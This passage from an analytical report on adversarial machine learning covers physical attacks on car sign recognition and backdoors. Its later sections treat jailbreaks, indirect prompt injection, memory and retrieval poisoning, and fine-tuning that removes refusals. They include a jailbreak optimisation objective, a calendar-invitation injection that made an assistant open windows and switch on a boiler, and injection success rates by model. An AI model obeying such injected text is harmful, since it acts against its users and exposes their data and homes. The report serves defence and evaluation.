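The simulator dropped detections at random, but on a real road, glare or an awkward angle can cause many misses in a row. Clustered misses would delete tracks more often, so the simulation may have understated the danger. On the other hand, the attackers had prepared the patterns for these particular detectors, which they could not easily do with a manufacturer's secret model.

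### Tests on commercial cars

The same group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then tried sign-hiding attacks on cars sold to the public in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Each car reads signs with a camera and shows them to the driver on a display. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the sign did not appear on the display when the driver needed it.

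They reproduced three published attacks, RP2 (the method behind the stop-sign stickers), SIB and FTE. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, one fast and one more accurate, for both stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They then drove each car past the signs three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons.

Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five functions to attack. With six versions of the attack for each function, there were 30 combinations:

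| Attack | Success against other models in the original paper | Stop signs, car 1 | Stop signs, car 2 | Speed limits, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Twenty-eight combinations never worked and the other two worked all three times, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, about an eighth of the average in the original papers. Those papers were also a poor guide to which attack would succeed. FTE had the best record and had fooled a commercial car before, but it failed on all four cars tested here. One version of RP2, the attack with the worst record, reliably hid stop signs from car 2.

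The average understates the risk to car 2. Two published methods hid a stop sign from it every time, and an attacker who practised on the same model of car would use one of them. The 28 other combinations that failed matter less to an owner of car 2. The researchers told the manufacturers about their results.

Each combination was also tested only three times. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three trials in about one case in 20. So the zeros show that these attacks are not reliable on these cars, but some of the attacks might still work sometimes. The researchers thought more trials were unlikely to change the results, because each drive gave the car many chances to detect the sign.

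### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains many of the failures. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, while a tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. These cars cleared a sign only after passing its location.

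This makes real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to plant. Suppose a car has *m* separate moments at which it could detect a sign and store it. A hiding attack has to work at every one of them, while a false sign has to register only once. If the attack hides the real sign at each moment with probability *h*, and a false sign registers at each moment with probability *a*, then

*chance of hiding the sign throughout = hᵐ*

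*chance that the false sign appears at least once = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ*

If a car checks ten independent frames for a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame has only a 35% chance of hiding it in all ten (0.9¹⁰). A false sign with a 10% chance of being detected in each frame has a 65% chance of being detected at least once. The hiding attack is nine times as effective per frame, but the false sign is more likely to succeed on the dashboard. If the frames aren't independent, for example because the light stays the same throughout, the two figures are closer to 90% and 10%.

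The number of moments depends on speed:

*m = d / vt*

Here *d* is the distance from which the car can read the sign, *v* is its speed, and *t* is the time it needs to store the sign. If *d* is 50 metres and *t* is one second, the car has about 22 chances to store the sign at 5 mph but only about four at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign on 90% of those chances would succeed in about 10% of drives at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. Driving at 5 mph was sensible on a roof, but it probably made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

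The researchers also estimated the effect of memory at 25 to 35 mph, using three detectors that the attackers had full knowledge of. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but by their estimate it would keep the sign off the display only 6.6% of the time. For SIB the figures were 87.1% and 45.1%, and for FTE 47.5% and 5.2%. RP2's second figure was low because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames taken 5 to 10 metres away, so a car had a good chance of detecting the sign at the last moment.

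A detection that late may be useless to a car that brakes by itself. At 30 mph the car needs 15 metres to stop, so if it detects a stop sign at 7 metres, it can display the sign but can't stop before the junction. The estimates therefore apply better to systems that only display signs to a driver than to self-driving cars.

Memory can't explain all of the failures. All six attacks on car 1 failed even though it did not keep signs in memory, while car 2, which did, was the only car the attacks fooled. Many attacks probably failed because a pattern prepared on a public model didn't fool the manufacturer's model.

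### False signs

If memory makes false signs easier to plant, attacks that plant them should work well on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns, designed with an image generator, that resemble logos or street art but that models detect as traffic signs. The researchers drove two production cars past the patterns ten times in each set-up, clearing the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that wasn't there. Only 21% of the 121 people who judged the images thought they contained a real sign.

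As in the rooftop tests, the researchers judged success by what the dashboard displayed. They studied the car's movement in a simulator, where it stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for earlier false signs. One earlier sign worked only from about 15 metres, even on the detector it was designed for, which left the car too little time to react. The new sign worked from 30 metres. A single detection may put a sign on the dashboard, but it affects the car's driving only if it happens early enough.

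A false stop sign is often less dangerous than a hidden one. Drivers behind a car that brakes for a false sign can see its brake lights, but drivers on the crossing road get no warning that a car is about to run a hidden one. The difference is smaller on a motorway. Ma and colleagues point out that a false 5 km/h limit there could cause a rear-end collision.

### Other sensors and the driver

A second sensor can catch some of a camera's errors. A pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt still reflects laser light, so a car with lidar may detect the person even if its camera model does not. The T-shirt simulation used only camera detections, so its collisions may overstate the risk for a car with lidar.

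But lidar can't read a speed limit. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that when a car recognises signs from camera images alone, no other sensor can correct its mistakes. A digital map could list permanent signs, but there is little evidence that ordinary cars use one for this. Wang and colleagues found evidence that cars from 13 of the 15 best-selling brands read signs. For 12 of those 13 brands, they found no evidence that the car combined its camera with another source.

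Attackers can also target the second sensor. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list an attack that adds one object to a scene to hide another from a lidar model, though researchers had shown it only on the model, not in a vehicle. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing measurements from different sensors and rejecting any that don't fit. An attacker who knows how the measurements should relate can fake a consistent set, but this often means interfering with several sensors at once. Higgins and colleagues also describe a much simpler attack, in which a small remote-controlled device covers a distance sensor during the journey.

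In a car that only displays signs, the driver makes the final decision. If stickers on a stop sign keep it from appearing on the dashboard, a driver who is watching the road can still see the sign. This protection weakens as people rely more on the system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that many accidents have happened after drivers fell asleep or let the car do more than its designers intended. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over. None of the experiments described here measured how often a driver would notice an attack and react in time.

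### Attackers inside the car

The worst results come from simulations in which the attacker can change the camera image before the model receives it. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, attacked a model that plans its path directly from camera images, without a separate stage to detect and track objects. They ran 120 simulated journeys without an attack and 120 with each of four attacks:

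| Attack on the camera image | Journeys completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 19 |
| Rotating and shifting the image (black-box) | 97 | 18 |
| HopSkipJump (black-box) | 62 | 56 |
| NewtonFool (white-box) | 20 | 99 |
| Basic iterative method (white-box) | 0 | 120 |

The remaining journeys ran out of time. Under the basic iterative method, the car turned right and drove off the road as soon as each run began.

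These results show how quickly bad images can lead to a crash when the driving system has no tracker, but not that such an attack is likely. Piazzesi and colleagues concede that it would require severe physical hacking of the vehicle, because cables normally carry the images from the camera to the computer.

Anyone with that much access would have easier options. In the same project as the road stickers, Tencent Keen Security Lab broke into the Tesla's Autopilot computer over a wireless connection and steered the car with a gamepad, without having to fool a model. The gamepad control worked without restriction at high speed while the car was in adaptive cruise control. Tesla has since fixed the flaw.

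Software faults can also cause crashes in simulation. Piazzesi and colleagues imitated such a fault by changing one randomly chosen value inside the network, and when the change could be very large, all 20 runs ended in a collision. So a carmaker has reason to check a model's outputs before the car acts on them, even if it never expects an attack.

### Backdoors and copied models

Backdoor attacks have been tested on vehicles far less often. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list backdoor attacks on models that read traffic signs, interpret lidar data, detect lanes or control traffic. In the traffic-control case, the trigger caused a traffic jam. Only the lane-detection attack used a vehicle, a small testbed, and the trigger made the model detect the wrong lanes. The *BadNets* experiments did not involve a car.

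A backdoored model's misreading of a sign would still have to get past the tracker and the sign memory. At the 90.3% success rate reported in *BadNets*, an attack on a car with ten independent chances to read the sign would succeed all ten times only 36% of the time.

But a poisoner can improve those odds in ways that an evasion attacker can't. A poisoner who controls the training can include examples of the trigger at every distance and in every light, until the model almost always responds to it. If the trigger worked 99% of the time at each moment, the attack would succeed from start to finish in 90% of attempts. The poisoner also doesn't need a pattern prepared on one model to fool another, the step at which most of the sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars probably failed. The obstacle is getting into the manufacturer's training process.

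Extraction would contribute to physical harm only indirectly, by giving an evasion attacker a copy of the car's model to practise on. Wang and colleagues' estimates don't show how much this would help. SIB's chance of keeping a sign off the display was 45.1% against the model its designers had used and 12.4% on average against six others. For RP2 and FTE, however, the estimates were higher against the other six. Some detectors are easier to fool than others, so a fair comparison would require attacking the same car with and without a copy of its model.

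### The search for injuries

None of the works described here documents a confirmed injury from a deliberate evasion, poisoning or extraction attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues included a Tesla's crash with a truck in their 2024 list of real-world incidents, but rated its cause as probably benign.

Investigators could miss such an attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that investigators often need the manufacturer's help and special software to read a car's data, and that many have no training in automated systems. A police report typically records the scene, the damage, interviews and any traffic violations. The stickers may be gone by the time anyone suspects the model, and a backdoor would not show in any of these records.

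Even so, the lack of known cases is some evidence that these attacks are rare. Instructions for fooling sign recognition have been public since 2017, and cars that read signs are now common. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can also remove the stop sign, which works on human drivers too and requires no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker would have more reason to fool the model if they wanted to affect only automated cars, or to make a crash look like the manufacturer's fault.

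### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful test would measure how production cars move at normal speeds on a closed track. Much of the equipment already exists. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe driving robots that operate a car's controls, and dummy pedestrians and vehicles on self-propelled platforms that a car can safely run over. Test centres, which use these to evaluate emergency braking, could add an altered stop sign and a dummy crossing the junction, then record where the car stops and whether it hits the dummy.

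Such a test would need many more runs than the rooftop experiment. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 5% of the time, a test centre would need to see it fail 59 times in a row. Wang and colleagues estimated that even 30 attempts per combination would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. An indoor track would keep the light constant but might not reproduce outdoor conditions.

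Researchers would have to test all three kinds of attack on the same vehicle to compare them. They could first try evasion with patterns prepared on public models, then with patterns prepared on a copy extracted from the car's own model, and finally install a backdoored version of the model and show it a trigger the same size as those patterns. This would require a manufacturer's cooperation, but it would separate how much damage each attack can do from how hard it is to carry out.

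The driver's role needs its own experiment. Volunteers in a driving simulator could use an assistance system long enough to start trusting it, then encounter a hidden stop sign or a false lane without warning. The share who intervened in time would show how much protection a driver provides. Drones and robots would need separate tests because they differ from cars in how they track objects, how quickly they can stop, and how close they come to people.

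None of these experiments would show how often attacks happen. To measure that, investigators would need cars to save the camera images and model outputs from the seconds before a crash. They could then replay the images through the car's own model and through a clean one trained separately. If only the car's model made the mistake, they would have a reason to look for a backdoor. If both did, they could inspect the images for a pattern someone had put there on purpose.

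## Whether the three categories fit language models and agents

Poisoning and extraction apply to language models and agents much as they do to image classifiers. Evasion fits less well, and NIST's 2025 list of attacks on generative AI doesn't include it. A road-sign recogniser does one task, and people can usually tell when it gets a sign wrong. A language model writes text on almost any subject, and an agent built on one can also act, because the software around the model carries out the commands it writes, shows it the results and prompts it for the next step.

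### NIST's scheme for generative AI

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any document the software fetches as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses in language model products to this mixing of instructions and data. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

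NIST replaces evasion with two attacks, which differ in who supplies the hostile text. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. The best-known example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to write something its developer has trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection (often just "prompt injection"), a third party puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

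The scheme also has its own list of attacker capabilities, shorter than the one for predictive AI:

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Typical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Some of the training examples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Query access | The attacker's own prompts | Jailbreaks, theft of the system prompt, model extraction |
| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model reads while running | Indirect prompt injection |
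| Model control | The weights, directly or through a fine-tuning service | Model poisoning, removal of refusals |

NIST keeps availability, integrity and privacy as attackers' goals and adds a fourth, misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. This category doesn't apply to a sign recogniser, which has no forbidden answers. A jailbroken model, however, may accurately answer a question it should have refused. That counts as evasion only if "wrong output" is stretched to include accurate answers that the model shouldn't have given to that user.

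The same technique can serve several goals. An injected instruction can make an agent summarise a document falsely, forward private emails, or work through a long, pointless task before it answers the user. The last is an attack on availability, much like an energy-latency attack.

### The case for calling it evasion

Jailbreaks and injections act on the live input and leave the weights alone, as stickers on a stop sign do. Attackers can also find some of them with similar mathematics. Suppose that *x* is a request the model would refuse, *s* is some text added to it, and *y\** is the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The attacker then tries to

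*maximise P(y\* | x + s) over s*

This is a search for an adversarial example that makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The search is harder with text than with images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word slightly, and so can use the gradient only to pick which words to try next.

Some of these attacks also transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues report that text optimised on models with public weights can work on models that outsiders can only query. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which people attacked agents based on 13 models. The researchers reran 44 of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and the success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. But none of the rerun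 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model with public weights, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak model may therefore learn little about attacking a strong one.

### The case against

In most research, an adversarial image has to stay close to a real image, which has a known right answer. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such original to stay close to. The model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything at any length. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of *ε*, the limit on how much the image can change, for comparing defences.

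Jailbreaks aren't limited to small changes to an input. This distinguishes them more from laboratory evasion than from real evasion, since the people who wore masks and wigs to fool face checks didn't keep their changes small either.

Deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded is also harder. Early researchers searched the answer for certain phrases, and later ones ask another language model to judge whether it is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target. A defence that uses the judge model to filter answers will get a perfect score, because it blocks exactly the answers the judge would have marked as harmful. Human judges don't necessarily do better, since few people could tell whether bomb instructions would work.

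Success is often much clearer for prompt injection. If the attacker wanted the agent to send an email, a program can check whether it did. But it is difficult to build a realistic test, with working tools and tasks that take many steps. Rando and colleagues note that many studies simulate these instead.

Robustness to both attacks is also hard to measure. For image classifiers, automated searches find stronger attacks than people do, so a model that withstands them has passed a demanding test. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still found better attacks on language models than software did. A low success rate in an automated test could therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

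Some argue that jailbreaks are the easier problem, because a developer only has to stop certain outputs from ever appearing, whereas an image classifier must give each label when it is right and withhold it when it is wrong. Rando and colleagues describe this view and reply that a user can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, so that no single answer looks dangerous.

The term "evasion" covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which hides the most useful difference between them for a defender, who gets hurt. Someone who jailbreaks a model is usually its user, and the victim may never have used it. In a prompt injection, the victim is often the user, but could also be a colleague whose emails the agent forwards. A company can respond to jailbreaks by watching for suspicious accounts and closing them, but doing the same after an injection would often punish the victim.

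### Poisoned documents and false memories

Many chatbots search a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who gets a document into the collection can influence the answers. Researchers call this "knowledge base poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection. They cite work in which a single document was enough to influence the answers.

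That is the better classification if the document contains instructions, because the attack doesn't change the training data or the weights. Deleting the document would end the attack, but retraining the model would not. The defender should therefore control who can add documents, record where each one came from, and keep the model from treating their contents as commands. If the document contains only a false claim, there is no instruction to detect. The model has worked correctly from bad evidence, so the remedy is to check the sources.

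The attack resembles poisoning in that it can affect many users over a long period, but only when the software retrieves the document. If a document is retrieved for 20% of questions on a subject, and the model follows its instructions in half of those cases, it affects 10% of the answers. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses injections as if they were malware, makes a similar point about a malicious calendar entry. The entry can take effect whenever the user asks about upcoming events, but it isn't guaranteed to.

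A false entry in an agent's memory lasts longer. Some assistants save notes about the user and consult them in later conversations. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) explains how an injection can exploit this in Google's Gemini assistant. During one conversation, the hostile text gets the assistant to save a note, such as an instruction to always recommend a certain investment. The paper relies on someone else's earlier demonstration of this and does not repeat it.

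A false note in an assistant's memory enters through prompt injection and then acts like poisoned data, since it keeps influencing the assistant after the original email or web page is gone. The defender needs a remedy for each stage. Asking the user to approve new notes would stop many false ones from being saved, and recording where each note came from would let the defender remove everything from a bad source. Tracing sources should work better here than for text from public websites, because an assistant's memory is short enough to read and has a known history.

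### Fine-tuning services and leaked emails

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a public interface, without giving them the weights. A customer can use this to train away the model's refusals. Vassilev and colleagues list the attack under model control, with misuse as its goal. Its mechanism is poisoning, since the attacker supplies harmful training examples that change the weights. But unlike an ordinary poisoner, who hides the result from the people who will use the model, this attacker wants to use the model personally.

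The usual defences against poisoning therefore need adjusting, because checking where the data came from is pointless when the customer is the attacker. The company can instead inspect the examples, test the finished model with dangerous requests before releasing it, and keep filtering its answers afterwards. It can do none of this once the weights are public.

Some researchers are trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning even when the attacker has access to the weights. Rando and colleagues consider this harder than resisting adversarial examples, because the attacker can change both the input and the weights. The weights often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input, which also makes such a defence harder to test properly.

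Attackers can also use a fine-tuning service for extraction. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that used one to recover personal information from a model's original training data. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore has to consider both risks.

An injected instruction can make an agent leak a user's emails, which the agent had permission to read. NIST classes this as a privacy compromise by means of indirect prompt injection. The attack resembles extraction because private data comes out of the system, but the emails were never in the training data.

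The category matters here because the standard defences against extraction would fail. Differential privacy protects training records, and a limit on queries would not stop an attack that needs only one email. The defender has to control where data can go. One method, information flow control, labels each piece of data and applies fixed rules to the labels. For example, once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, the software could stop it from sending private data to an outside address without the user's approval. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that works this way.

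Such a rule works even if the injection completely fools the model, but it also interrupts legitimate tasks. For example, an agent that reads a supplier's email and replies with an invoice meets all the rule's conditions. Vassilev and colleagues mention a related design that divides the work between several models with different permissions, so that the one reading untrusted text can't take sensitive actions.

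### Physical effects through language

An injection can also control physical devices. Nassi and colleagues sent their own account a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the title along with the rest of the calendar. After the user's next ordinary reply, it opened the home's windows, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights, each in a separate trial.

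Google had tried to prevent this by dividing Gemini into several agents. Only a central coordinating model could start another agent, so the calendar agent couldn't operate the windows. The separation failed because the coordinator had to read the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and that output contained the hostile instructions.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address and, depending on the victim's settings, perhaps some earlier contact. The attacker did not have to train a surrogate model or print a pattern. The attack also did not have to get past a tracker, because a single command from the assistant can be enough to move a window in a connected home. The experiment therefore achieved system-level success on a commercial product. The researchers ran it in their own environment, and nobody was injured.

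Nassi and colleagues rated the danger with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. They called the safety impact severe for an open window, because a burglar could climb in, and moderate for the boiler and lights. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. These ratings are their own judgement, and they assumed that most of the attacks were very likely to work.

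Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had sent it videos of them. It has since added stricter handling of web links, classifiers that look for injections, and requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, though these requests protect users only if they read them. With such measures in place, Nassi and colleagues put the remaining risk between very low and medium.

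Injected text could cause a wider range of physical actions through a robot than through windows and boilers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress in robotics tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the company's description of robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap under the model's control, and of improvement on tasks the model had never trained for. These tests measured skill, not resistance to attack.

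A robot of this kind could encounter hostile instructions on a printed label, in a document or in speech. An attack on its perception has to make it mistake one object for another. With an injection, the model could read the label correctly and still make the error of obeying it, so a more accurate vision system would not help. Limits on force and speed, enforced outside the model, would reduce the harm from either attack. Nassi and colleagues raise the same concern about language models in vehicles and humanoid robots.

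### How often injection succeeds

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. The attacker had to make the agent do something harmful, such as marking an urgent email as read, and in most scenarios also had to keep any sign of this out of the agent's final reply.

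The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's capability and its safety was weak and could easily have been chance. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and over good and failed ideas. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the more resistant models, at least half worked again, so someone who already has a working attack on Opus 4.5 has much better odds than 0.5%.

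Developers' own tests show that the setting matters a lot. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives results for Claude Opus 4.8, and an earlier VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* give figures for later models.

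| Model, 2026 | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, May | Browser, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with | VentureBeat |
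| Opus 5, July | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, July | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct attacks | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6, three versions, August | Indirect attacks | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The safeguards are extra checks around the model. They made a very large difference for Opus 4.8 in a browser and a modest one for Opus 4.6 against a persistent attacker, so a developer can't assume they will work equally well in every setting.

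Opus 5's perfect score in the browser is a real improvement, but the test had only 129 scenarios. If they were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of those situations. The OpenAI results support NIST's decision to separate direct from indirect attacks, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted direct attacks far better than indirect ones. However, the two tests used different attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

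Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test of the older Opus 4.5 in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have brought the last figure to about 99%. Evidently, attacks kept failing in some situations however often the attacker tried, and a developer could learn from what those situations have in common.

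*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing different companies' models on these figures. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work. Its automated attacker, Shade, writes an injection for a chosen point in each recording, and the model under test continues from that point. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so it may be better at attacking Claude than at attacking rival models. A model may also behave oddly when it has to continue another model's work.

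### Testing whether the categories help

The three categories are useful to defenders if they help them decide what to repair. Researchers could test this by giving security teams a set of agent failures with known causes, including backdoors, false memories, injected web pages and leaked emails. Some teams would diagnose the failures as evasion, poisoning or extraction, and others would use NIST's four capabilities. The researchers would then repeat each attack to see which teams' repairs had worked. If the teams using the older categories kept retraining models to remove a false memory, or limiting queries to stop an email leak, those categories would be doing harm.

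A second experiment could apply one defence at a time to the same agent and measure its effect on every kind of attack. Suppose training on known prompt injections made new ones less successful but had no effect on backdoors or model copying, and checking the sources of training data stopped only backdoors. A developer would then have good reason to keep the categories separate and budget for each.

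The division would look less useful if one defence worked across categories. A likely candidate is checking every command before an agent runs it. Hu and colleagues recommended this against backdoors planted in pretraining, and it could also block a command that came from a web page, since the check doesn't depend on why the model issued the command. But it wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving a patient false medical advice or a rival from copying a model using its answers, because neither involves a command.
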